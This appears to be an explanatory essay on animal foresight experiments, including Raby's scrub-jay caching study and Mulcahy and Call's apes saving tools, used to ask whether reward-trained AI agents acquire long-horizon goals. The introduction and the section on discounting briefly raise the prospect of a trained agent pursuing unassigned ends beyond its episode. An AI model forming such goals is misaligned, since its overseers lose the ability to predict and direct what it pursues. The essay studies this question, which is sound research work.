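# What animal foresight experiments imply about whether reinforcement learners acquire long-horizon goals

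## The basic ideas of planning, reward and goals

A western scrub-jay, a North American bird of the crow family, will hide pine nuts in the evening and dig them up the next day. The bird benefits only when it eats them, so hiding them is future-oriented behaviour, meaning behaviour whose benefit comes later, whatever produces it. It is harder to tell whether the jay hides the nuts in order to eat them later, and psychologists have run experiments on jays, ravens and apes to find out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar question about the programs they train with rewards. They want to know whether this training produces goals that extend far beyond the current task, because a program with such goals might pursue ends that nobody gave it.

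Foresight, or planning for the future, means choosing an act now because of a future outcome that the agent represents. An agent is anything that acts, whether animal or program, and it represents an outcome by holding some internal stand-in for it. For foresight, that stand-in must affect the choice. Watching a jay bury nuts is not enough to show foresight, because a jay that foresees its hunger and one that merely has an urge to bury things would bury them in the same way. An experiment must therefore rule out other reasons an animal might do something useful ahead of time.

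### Selection, learning and foresight

Natural selection can prepare an organism for events that it cannot imagine. As the gut bacterium *E. coli* moves through the human digestive tract, it encounters the sugar lactose first and the sugar maltose later, and it switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches the maltose. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley (2022), in *Instinct vs. Insight*, point out that this requires only genetic variation and a reliable order of events. Strains that switched at the right time out-reproduced strains that switched too early or too late.

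They explain hoarding by squirrels in the same way. A young squirrel that has never lived through a winter still collects and stores food, so it cannot be acting on a memory of winter hunger. Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry in a German school encyclopedia, describes experiments in which squirrels were raised alone and on powdered food. When first offered a nut, these squirrels scratched at the ground, laid the nut down, covered it and tamped the soil, just as an experienced squirrel does.

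Inherited routines of this kind tend to be rigid. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with the underside of her bill, and if an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she completes the movement without it. Such rigidity is a fair sign that a behaviour doesn't involve foresight, but flexibility is a much weaker sign that it does, because learning also makes behaviour flexible.

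Jays' hoarding is at least partly inherited. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, describes young ravens and scrub-jays that pushed objects into the ground before they could retrieve a fully hidden item on their own. Birds at that stage can hardly be storing food for the future, and they hid food in a functional way only later. It remains an open question whether adult jays represent the future and choose what to hide, and where, to suit it.

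The second source of future-oriented behaviour is associative learning, in which an animal learns links between stimuli, actions and rewards without simulating possible futures. A jay that has often found food in one corner of its cage may come to prefer that corner, and may then hide food there without thinking about the next morning. Through conditioned reinforcement, a neutral thing that regularly precedes a reward can also become rewarding itself. If a click regularly comes before food, for example, an animal will start to work for the click. This complicates tool experiments in particular, because an ape may hold on to a stick only because sticks have preceded grapes so often that the stick itself has become attractive.

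Such learning produces what people call habits. In a classic example from 1890, William James described a man who goes upstairs to change for dinner and finds that he has put on his nightclothes and got into bed. Each step followed the one before, as it always had, and the man lost track of his plan to dress for dinner.

Foresight is the remaining source of useful acts, and there are reasons to expect it to be rare. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (2013) argues that orangutans plan, but acknowledges that most animals probably manage well without planning. Innate rules can produce a nearly optimal schedule even for long-distance migration, associative learning may do equally well in other cases, and the larger brain that planning needs uses more calories. Because innate rules, associative learning and foresight can all produce useful acts, an act's usefulness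 is not evidence of foresight.

The best-known account of the limits of animal foresight is the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the claim that only humans can act for a future need, meaning one they do not have now but will have later. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis formulated it in 1997 and named it after the psychologists whose writings they drew on, Wolfgang Köhler, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. Under the hypothesis, other animals can still do a good deal of planning for present needs, as when a hungry ape fetches a stick to reach a banana. The hypothesis rules out an ape with a full stomach saving the stick for tomorrow's hunger. Experimenters can test this by feeding an animal until it no longer wants a food, then seeing whether it still stores that food for a time when it will want it.

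Animals can fail to plan even for a present need. Suddendorf and colleagues describe two dolphins, Bob and Toby, that had to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside before a door closed about fifteen seconds later. They did this easily when the stick was close by. When the researchers put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins still dropped the weight first, swam for the stick, found the door shut and eventually gave up. They could have solved the problem by fetching the stick first. Yet on another task, the same dolphins learned to carry several weights at once to save trips.

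These mixed results fit a difference of degree between humans and other animals better than a sharp line. *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* (2019) takes roughly that view. It argues that humans probably have more extensive memories and plans than rats or chimpanzees, and that this growth in scale may have helped drive the evolution of language.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a good test for a smaller question, whether an animal acts with any outcome in mind. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes goal-directed actions, which an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, from habits, which it performs without one. To tell them apart, an experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the animal and checks whether it stops performing the action before it has relearned anything.

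*Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Christopher Adams. A rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then pairs the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rat develops an aversion to the food. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but pressing it now brings nothing. If food still arrived, the rat could learn from experience that pressing leads to something nasty. Without food, it can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Rats with moderate training pressed less.

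In 1981, Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever less after being ill because they have become averse to the food it earns, or because illness reduces pressing in general. They used two foods, ordinary pellets and sugar pellets. Pressing earned one of them, and the other arrived while the rat was not pressing. The experimenters then made each rat averse to one of the foods. Rats pressed less if they were averse to the food that pressing had earned than if they were averse to the other, so they had learned which food the lever produced.

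Experimenters can also make a food less appealing without illness, by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank liquid food for 45 minutes before the test, in either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing. With long practice, actions tend to become habits, and an animal acting from habit keeps pressing for a food it no longer wants.

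The devaluation test is the clearest evidence that an animal without language can act on a represented outcome. But the food arrives moments after the press, and the test changes only how much the rat likes the food now. A defender of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis can therefore accept all these results. To prepare for breakfast, the jay would need the same sort of knowledge about an outcome a night away and a hunger it does not yet feel.

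### Learning from reward

Computer scientists arrived at a similar division through engineering. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to make a series of decisions using reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which the agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The environment responds with a new observation, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and the loop repeats. An episode is the period over which training adds up reward, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. From here on, "reward training" means training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. The procedure does not require the agent to know that there is a reward, or to want it.

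Rewards often come long after the actions that led to them. A chess player may win on move 60 because of a good choice on move 20, despite a blunder on move 31. Training then has to reinforce the choice on move 20 without reinforcing the blunder. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward.

One common solution passes value backwards a step at a time. For example, an agent might walk through three rooms in a row and find food worth 1 as it leaves the third. It keeps an estimate of the reward to come for each room, starting at zero. Whenever it leaves a room, it replaces that room's estimate with the reward it just got plus 0.9 times the estimate for the room it enters. After the first walk, the third room's estimate is 1 and the others are still zero. After the second walk, the middle room's estimate is 0.9, and after the third,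 the first room's is 0.81. If the first room also has a side door that leads nowhere, the agent will now prefer the door towards the food because the room behind it has a higher estimate. The agent can do this without representing the food two rooms away.

This is model-free learning, in which the agent learns directly which actions lead to reward. In model-based learning, the agent learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions. A model-based agent in the same building would learn that the first room leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third to food, and would use this to work out its route.

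If the food is then poisoned and both agents learn this elsewhere, the model-based agent recalculates and stays away. The model-free agent still has a value of 0.81 stored for the first room, so it sets off as before. It needs three more walks before the food's lower value reaches the start. This is a computational version of the devaluation test. Experiments with people support the parallel. Those who relied more on model-based learning in a sequence of decisions also responded more strongly when the experimenters devalued a reward.

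The example of the three rooms also shows why a long delay between action and reward is weak evidence of planning. Model-free learning can gradually assign value to an action taken long before the reward, given enough repetitions and a chain of recognisable situations in between. An animal that prepares hours ahead on the hundredth trial may therefore have learned as the model-free agent did, but correct preparation on the first trial is much harder to explain that way.

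### How much a distant reward counts

The 0.9 in that example was a discount factor, for which the usual symbol is the Greek letter γ (gamma). It is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. The quantity that the training process tries to make as large as possible, the discounted return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1 all rewards count alike, which is workable if the episode is sure to end; otherwise the sum can grow without limit.

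The discount factor γ implies a rough horizon. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is 1 now plus γ times the same return from the next step on, so G = 1 + γG, and G = 1/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calculates that with γ = 0.9 the return is 10, the same as counting ten steps in full and ignoring everything afterwards. Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so the agent can expect to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. If a step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

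For γ = 0.99, the example used in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rule gives a horizon of about 100 steps. The weight on a reward shrinks gradually with delay, with no cutoff at step 100. A reward 69 steps away counts for half its value, and one 100 steps away for a little over a third. At 1,000 steps the weight is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a reward that far away would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count as much.

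| Delay of the reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 steps | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

The designer chooses how long a step lasts, so we can convert a discount factor into hours or days only if we know the step length. If the jay's breakfast is fourteen hours away and γ = 0.99, breakfast keeps 87% of its value with one-hour steps but less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of it with one-second steps.

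The discount factor determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it doesn't show how far ahead the trained agent looks. The model-free agent in the three rooms learned to act for a reward several steps away without representing any of those steps. The end of an episode also limits what training strengthens. Rewards after that point add nothing to the return, so training doesn't directly encourage behaviour whose benefits come only later. A trained agent may still come to care about what happens after the episode, and the way the return is calculated doesn't settle whether it will.

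### Learning by imitation

A program can also learn by imitation, which means training it to reproduce recorded behaviour. For a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, that behaviour is human text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training then adjusts the model to make the token the writer actually used more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models. The model's score is an average over all the tokens in a text, and it doesn't depend on what the text leads to or whether anything described in it worked.

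According to Murphy, today's language models first learn to imitate text from the web, and developers then improve them with further training that includes reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, developers usually also train the models to imitate answers that people have prepared. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that models trained to reproduce good answers do not always learn which answers people find useful, so developers add reinforcement learning, which scores the answers the models themselves produce.

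This order complicates any comparison with animals, because a jay, for example, has no collection of other birds' plans to copy. A written plan for a journey reflects the foresight of the person who wrote it. A model that learns to continue such plans will produce steps that serve later steps, but it might do this because it has learned to plan or because it has learned what plans look like.

### Task horizon, planning horizon and long-horizon goal

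"Long-horizon" can refer to at least three different things, which people easily confuse. A lorry driver who brings a load from Lisbon to Warsaw in four days has a task horizon (how long a task she can complete) of at least four days. But if she does it by obeying a navigation device one turn at a time, without knowing which country comes next, her planning horizon (how far ahead she represents outcomes when she chooses) is a few hundred metres.

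Suppose instead that she plans fuel, rest stops and weather for the whole route before she leaves. Now her planning horizon is four days as well. But if the firm cancels the load on the second morning, she turns round and never thinks of it again, so she still lacks a long-horizon goal. A long-horizon goal is a lasting preference, guiding action now, about outcomes well beyond the present task or episode. She would have one if she took the worst-paid routes this year because they would help her to own a haulage firm in ten years.

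Evidence of a long task horizon is weak evidence of a long planning horizon, and evidence of a long planning horizon is weak evidence of long-horizon goals. An AI agent that finishes a day's work has shown a long task horizon. A jay that hid nuts because it foresaw the morning would have a planning horizon of one night, but its goal might well extend no further than breakfast.

Some researchers think reward alone can produce long-range planning, while others think humans get it from language and culture. Experiments on animals without language are relevant to this disagreement, because any foresight a jay or an ape has must come from something other than language and culture.

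## Jays that hide food for tomorrow

Most of this debate goes back to an experiment that Caroline Raby and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge published in 2007. The experiment took six days and tested whether eight western scrub-jays would store food in a place where they had learned that they would be hungry the next morning.

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes a cage with three connected rooms in a row. Every evening the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not bury, and then went without food overnight. In the morning the experimenters moved each bird into one of the end rooms for two hours. One end room always contained breakfast and the other never did. Each bird spent three mornings in each end room.

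On the sixth evening the birds got whole pine nuts, and both end rooms had trays of sand. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* that this was the birds' only chance in the experiment to cache, or hide food to eat later. Yong reports that the jays put three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the room with it.

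If the jays had only learned to prefer places where food turns up, they would have buried the nuts in the other room. But Raby noted that a bird that has spent three hungry mornings in a room may link the room with hunger, and that link alone might make it bury nuts there without any thought of tomorrow.

She therefore ran a second experiment in which the birds got breakfast every morning, peanuts in one end room and dog kibble in the other. On the test evening they could store both foods. Sohn reports in *A meal plan for birds* that they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. Associating one room with hunger can't explain that, because the birds had eaten breakfast in both.

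In both experiments, each bird had only one evening to store food, and much of the experiments' value comes from this. If the jays had received whole nuts every evening, they would have buried some in each room and dug them up in the morning, and the nuts in the room without breakfast would have been far more welcome. After a few rounds they might have formed a habit of burying nuts there, much as the model-free agent in the three rooms learned to head for the food. The powder prevented this. By the sixth evening the birds had learned something about the rooms, but they had never stored or recovered a nut in either one, so no reward could have strengthened their choice.

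Raby varied what the rooms would offer but not what the birds wanted. Present appetite can't explain why a jay preferred one room to the other, since its appetite was the same in both. But a test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis needs birds that don't want the food when they store it.

### Storing food the bird has had enough of

Correia, Dickinson and Clayton did this, also in 2007 and with scrub-jays. They relied on specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten a lot of one food has less appetite for that food but not for others. Thom and Clayton (2014) describe the procedure in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. The jays could store peanuts and kibble. They ate their fill of one food before storing and of the other before recovering their stores. A bird that filled up on peanuts before storing would therefore want kibble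 while it was storing but peanuts when it came back.

On the first trial, the birds stored less of the food they had just filled up on, as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis predicts. On the second and third trials, they instead stored the food they would want at recovery, although they had little appetite for it at the time.

That switch could reflect foresight or just the effect of reward. On the first trial, a jay could not know which food it would be full of when it returned, so foresight could not have helped it choose. The first recovery gave it that information, but also rewarded it for any of the right food it had stored, and reward can change behaviour without foresight. Because the information and the reward came together, the experiment cannot show which of them changed the birds' choices.

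In 2012 Cheke and Clayton reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, a related species that lives largely on stored acorns during the lean season. Correia's team had compared separate groups of birds, whereas Cheke and Clayton compared the same birds under different conditions. Their jays would want different foods on two future occasions, so a general shift towards one food would not have been enough. The birds again stored food they had little desire for at the time. As in the earlier study, they had repeated sessions and could learn from the first recovery what had paid off.

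Suddendorf and Corballis, who had formulated the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, did not accept that Correia's scrub-jays had anticipated a desire. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* recounts their objection that the birds did not prefer to store the food that was going to become more desirable. The birds could still have switched toward that food, because a bird can store more peanuts than it did on its first trial and still store no more peanuts than kibble.

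### Two explanations without foresight

Critics of the planning interpretation have two other explanations to offer, and neither needs a jay to represent tomorrow.

According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, the jay learns when it recovers its food. When it digs up food that it wants, it remembers storing that food there, and the good outcome reinforces the earlier act of storing it. In Correia's experiment, a bird full of peanuts might bury mostly kibble and only a few peanuts. It returns full of kibble, so the peanuts are the best thing it finds. It remembers burying them, and burying peanuts becomes more attractive. At the next session it buries more peanuts, even though it is again full of them and does not imagine its next meal.

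A jay that can recall burying food can credit that act directly when it recovers the food hours later, so a single recovery is enough. This solves the credit assignment problem faster than passing value back one step at a time, and it would explain why the birds in Correia's experiment had already switched by the second trial.

The explanation does require a good memory, and there is evidence that jays have one. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which Clayton and Dickinson published in 1998. Scrub-jays stored waxworms, which they love, in one tray and peanuts in another. They learned that the worms were still fresh four hours after storing but had rotted after 124 hours. The experimenters then emptied the trays so that smell could not help the birds. The jays searched the worm tray when they had stored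 the worms four hours before, and the peanut tray after 124 hours. Psychologists call this ability to recall what was stored, where and how long ago "episodic-like memory", whether or not the bird relives the event as a person would.

Eurasian jays also seem to remember details that they had no reason to note. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* (Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton, 2024) describes an experiment in which seven jays watched a person hide mealworms under one of four cups. The jays had already learned to find food by the cup's position. In the test, the experimenter took each bird away for ten minutes, removed the worms and rearranged the cups somewhere else, so only the cups' markings identified the right one. The jays chose it more often than one time in four, the rate expected from guessing. Jays leave food stored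 for much longer than ten minutes, so the result makes mnemonic association more plausible but doesn't show that jays learn this way.

Mnemonic association cannot explain Raby's results, because her birds had no earlier caching to recall. To explain those results, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays have an inborn tendency to store a food where they have not been finding it, which others now call the compensatory caching hypothesis. This spreads each food around, so a thief cannot take all of it from one place. The behaviour of wild American crows fits this hypothesis. Observers at walnut trees never saw the crows bury nuts close to the tree, and some crows carried nuts as far as two kilometres.

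Amodio and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this tendency. For each food, a jay attaches a weight w to each possible hiding place, and it hides more where the weight is higher. With three places and no experience of peanuts in any of them, the weights are equal:

w(A) = w(B) = w(C)

If the bird then finds peanuts in A, the weight for A drops:

w(A) < w(B) = w(C)

The next time the bird has peanuts to hide, it puts most of them in B and C. Under the same rule, it hides pine nuts in the room without breakfast and peanuts in the kibble room. The weights record only what the bird has found in the past, and nothing in the rule refers to the next morning.

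Compensatory caching explains both of Raby's experiments but not why satiated birds changed their choices from one trial to the next. Mnemonic association explains Correia's experiment and Cheke and Clayton's. A critic therefore needs two explanations for results that foresight alone would explain. This does count against the critic's account, but I think not heavily, because an animal could easily have both an inborn tendency to spread its caches and a memory for what worked before.

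 *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, which formalises 28 published caching experiments, takes up the same question with a computer model.

An experiment that combined the strengths of both designs would be harder to explain away. Over several days, the birds would learn which food they would be full of each morning, without storing anything. They would then have one evening to store food, after filling up on the one they would want the next morning. Mnemonic association could not explain a correct choice, because the birds would have no earlier caching to recall, and neither could compensatory caching if both foods had been equally common in every room.

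Jays may also hoard partly without regard to the future. Thom and Clayton describe the drive to cache as separate from the drive to eat and fairly inflexible, since scrub-jays keep hiding food even when they never get any of it back. To test whether the birds care how long they must wait, Thom and Clayton gave eight scrub-jays mealworms and three trays to hide them in, then returned one tray after an hour, another after 25 hours and the last after 49. Mealworms spoil quickly and other jays steal them, so a bird that looked ahead should favour the one-hour tray. Over eight trials, the jays showed no sign of favouring it.

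In a follow-up with a single tray, the jays hid an average of 5.24 waxworms when the tray came back after seven minutes and 4.97 when it came back after 26 hours. Rats and pigeons choosing between rewards usually refuse to wait more than a few seconds for a larger one. The jays may never have learned which delay went with which tray, so the result does not prove that they ignore delay. But it does not support the idea that a jay weighs a future meal, and discounts it for the wait, each time it hides a worm.

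### Setting planning against compensation

In Raby's experiments, a room that had lacked peanuts in the past would also lack them the next day, so a bird relying on past experience would store the same food as a bird anticipating the next day. Amodio and colleagues tried to distinguish between these two strategies by testing Eurasian jays on a schedule in which the food in each room kept changing.

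For nine days, each jay spent fifteen minutes a day in one room, rotating through rooms A, B and C. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts, so the food in each room changed from one visit to the next. Over its three visits, each room provided one food twice and the other once, and the scarcer food was due there next. The predictions for a bird that started in room A with peanuts were as follows.

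| Room | Food on the three visits | Food due next | A planning bird stores | A compensating bird stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| B | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| C | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

A compensating jay would put macadamias in room A because it has rarely found them there, while a planning jay would put peanuts there because the macadamias will be there anyway. The researchers also allowed for a jay that plans only one day ahead, which would put peanuts in room A and ignore the other two rooms.

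About three hours after the ninth visit, each bird got a bowl of 25 peanuts and 25 macadamia halves and had fifteen minutes to hide them in any of the rooms. Six birds took part, because three of the original nine had dropped out in the preliminary tests. Two of the six provided almost no data, since Quito hid no food and Wellington hid only one peanut.

The team compared thirteen statistical models of how the birds chose where to hide the nuts. They calculated each model's posterior probability, which is how probable it is given the data, assuming that one of the thirteen is right and that all were equally likely beforehand. A model in which each bird had its own taste in nuts and ignored the room had a probability of 0.997. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014, and the best compensatory caching model 0.00001.

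Those figures favor simple food preference over planning by about 700 to one. But they compare particular patterns of nuts in three trays, so they are not the odds that jays lack foresight. Planning's lead over compensation is also weak evidence, because it came from one bird, Lisbon, who hid seven items, all exactly where a planning bird should. Without Lisbon, compensation fit slightly better than planning.

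The schedule may have been too hard for the birds to follow, so in 2018 the researchers tried an easier one and registered their plan publicly before the first visit. Each jay now got only its favourite kind of nut, with a full bowl one day and an empty one the next. Six birds completed the test, five of them for the second time. An even spread over the rooms scored 0.72, compensatory caching 0.16 and planning 0.002. Quito, which had hidden nothing the year before, put nine, eight and eight nuts in the three rooms. The score for an even spread was only four and a half times that for compensatory caching, so compensatory caching remains plausible here, while planning again did badly.

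These results are weaker evidence against planning than they appear. To anticipate the next breakfast, a jay had to keep track of two cycles, and their combination repeats only every six days, so the birds had seen it one and a half times. In Raby's experiment, the rooms never changed, and the birds spent two hours in them on each visit. The Eurasian jays could also see other members of their group using the same rooms, which may have interfered with what they learned. A wild jay is also unlikely to find a tree that has acorns only every other day.

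The test also made compensatory caching hard to detect. In Raby's experiments, a room had offered a given food on all three visits or on none, whereas here it had offered the food on two visits or on one. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that, with one test per bird, they could have missed a modest effect of either kind. They conclude that their results are inconsistent only with very large effects.

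### Canada jays and small samples

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) poses a more direct challenge. The study followed Raby's procedure and found that Canada jays, given the chance to store food for a predictable shortage, put it where food was usually available, whereas scrub-jays had done the opposite. The Canada jays behaved as a bird would if it had just come to like the place where it kept finding food.

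Canada jays live all year in the forests of northern North America, where they depend on stored food in winter and feed it to their young. Martin, in *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, found that captive birds chose to hide food in conifers, which help to preserve it, protected their stores when there was a risk of theft, and adjusted the balance of nutrients in what they hid. Yet in the same research, they failed to prepare for a shortage a short time away. A species can evidently store food well for winter without being able to prepare for the next morning, which is what we would expect if natural selection had shaped its winter storing.

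Chance may account for part of the difference, because experiments on captive jays usually involve only a handful of birds. Suppose an experimenter tests six birds and counts how many prefer each of two rooms. If the birds are really indifferent, the probability that all six appear to prefer the same room is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The probability that at least five do is about 0.22. These are the two-sided p-values for a 6–0 and a 5–1 split, so one distracted bird can make the result statistically insignificant. But a small sample explains a missing effect better than it explains a preference for the wrong room. The same doubt applies to Raby's result, which came from eight birds.

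Another possibility is that the species really do differ. Scrub-jays store many kinds of food throughout the year and often recover it soon afterwards, so a shortage the next morning may matter more to them than to a bird storing food for months of snow. This would fit both results, but it is an explanation after the fact, and nobody can judge it until the scrub-jay result has been shown to hold up.

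Other findings about jays have not always been replicated. Earlier experiments suggested that Eurasian jays, when another jay is watching, hide food according to what the watcher can see and what it has just eaten. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* reports that neither effect appeared when the experiments were repeated with seven birds. eLife's *Are jays as smart as they seem?* concludes that this raises questions about the repeatability of food-hiding experiments across the crow family.

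The work is hard to repeat, even for the researchers who did it first. When Worsfold and her colleagues returned to the memory experiment with worms and nuts, only four of their eleven scrub-jays completed it. Most of the others would not store both foods, stopped storing food or ignored the trays. With four birds, the lowest p-value the team's main pairwise test could produce was 0.068, so even a perfect result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

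Reviewers still interpret the evidence differently. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* calls the satiety experiments "clear evidence" against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, although it also describes the evidence for planning in animals as highly controversial. "Clear evidence" seems too strong, because the birds in those experiments chose correctly only after a rewarded recovery. Raby's experiments avoid that weakness and remain the best evidence that jays provide for the next day. Boyle (2021) warns that replications in this field rarely settle disputes, because researchers can usually attribute a different result to some difference in the birds or the procedure. It therefore makes sense to begin with the same species and the same rooms, and Amodio and colleagues recommend repeating Raby's experiments in scrub-jays before anyone tries to explain why other jays behave differently.

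## Apes that save tools

Jays hoard by nature, so a jay that puts the right food in the right room might still be following an inherited rule about where to hide things. Great apes don't hoard, so an ape that keeps a stick for hours and then uses it can't be acting on an instinct for storing food. The remaining explanations are foresight or something the ape has learned.

Most experiments on this question follow a proposal by the psychologist Endel Tulving, who believed that only humans can re-experience past events and imagine future ones. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) retells the Estonian children's story behind it. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. Tulving said he would have to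 give up his view if an animal passed a similar test.

Two researchers in Leipzig, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, published the first such test with apes, in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006).

### Keeping a tool for an hour or a night

Mulcahy and Call first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus (Scientific American, *Apes Able to Think Ahead*). To get grapes, for example, an ape had to push a plastic pipe into a slot. Each ape had at least eleven practice trials with the pipe, according to Lind's *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018).

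Three of the bonobos and three of the orangutans then took the first test, one at a time. Each ape entered a room where it could see the apparatus and the grapes, but a panel blocked its access. Two suitable tools and six useless objects lay in the room, and the ape had five minutes to pick up whatever it wanted. The experimenters then moved it to a waiting room and cleared away everything it had left behind. An hour later they removed the panel and let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

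Each ape did this sixteen times. Scarf and colleagues give the outcome of every trial, so readers can compare the first half of the test with the second.

| Ape | Species | Successes in 16 trials | Trials 1–8 | Trials 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dokana | orangutan | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Toba | orangutan | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Walter | orangutan | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Kuno | bonobo | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Limbuko | bonobo | 5 | 1 | 4 |
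| Joey | bonobo | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The apes averaged 7 successes, or 5.4 without Dokana. Scarf and colleagues estimated that an ape would succeed by chance about one time in eight, assuming that it picks a suitable tool one time in four and carries it there and back one time in two. By that standard, after a correction for the number of animals, Dokana, Kuno and Toba did better than chance and the other three did not.

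Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who studies chimpanzees, was unconvinced. In Science News' *Mental Leap*, he points out that most of the apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, which is what he would expect if they were learning to associate the pipe with grapes. The trial records only partly support him. Kuno and Limbuko improved a good deal, but Walter got worse, and the total for all six apes rose only from 19 successes to 23. Joey, Toba and Dokana succeeded on their first trial.

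The apes had already used the pipe to get grapes many times. They had no such experience with the other objects, which Povinelli says meant nothing to them. Conditioned reinforcement may therefore have made the pipe the most attractive thing in the room before the test began. First-trial success would be strong evidence of foresight if the apes had been new to the task, as Raby's jays were on their one evening with whole nuts.

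In the second experiment, Mulcahy and Call made Dokana and Kuno wait 14 hours overnight. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that Dokana returned with a suitable tool on 7 of 11 trials. According to Scientific American, Kuno did so on 8 of 12, a higher rate than after a one-hour wait.

For an ape that has learned to value the pipe, a delay of a night may not be much harder than a delay of an hour. Lind stresses that animals remember for a very long time what a stimulus is worth and what to do with it. An ape that finds the pipe attractive in the evening will still find it attractive in the morning, so it only has to keep the pipe overnight. The length of the delay is therefore little evidence of how far ahead the ape was looking when it chose.

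In both experiments the apes could see the apparatus while they chose, which might have prompted them to take the pipe. Mulcahy and Call removed this prompt in a third experiment, in which two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to pull in a bottle of juice. The apes again saved the tool for an hour and used it, but less often than in the earlier experiments.

### The fourth experiment

The apes might have taken the tool because of the task ahead, or only because food had followed when they carried it. Mulcahy and Call tried to separate these explanations by testing apes that had learned to use the hook in training but had not taken part in the earlier tests. The procedure was like that of the third experiment, except that the returning ape found no task to do and got the reward just for bringing back the hook. An ape that had learned that carrying the hook brings food should do well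 here, while an ape that carried the hook in order to use it would have no reason to bring it back.

The apes did badly, with 2 correct returns in 16 trials according to Lind. He mentions two new apes in one place and four in another, while Science News describes four, of which two never brought the tool and two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the successes in their other experiments were genuine planning.

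Lind, who simulated the study with a learning model, thinks the result is hard to interpret. In the third experiment, juice followed as soon as the ape used the hook, so every success made the hook more valuable and strengthened the habit of using it. In the fourth, the ape picked up the hook, waited an hour, carried it through a door and got a reward that had no visible connection with it. An animal that learns by association should also find the fourth task harder to learn. An ape that never brought the hook back didn't get the reward that was supposed to teach it to do so.

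The comparison itself is also flawed, because the third experiment had already hidden the apparatus during the choice. On their first trial, the new apes could not have known that there would be nothing to use the hook on. An ape that planned had as much reason to take the hook as before, and so did an ape that merely liked hooks. Any difference between the results of the two experiments must then come from what the apes learned during the trials or from differences between the apes. With so few animals, individual differences could easily be the whole explanation. Joey, for example, scored 2 out of 16 in the ordinary test.

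Mulcahy later acknowledged some of these doubts in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (2018), calling it contentious whether the earlier findings show foresight. None of the apes secured their tools or hid them from rivals, and they often lost their tools.

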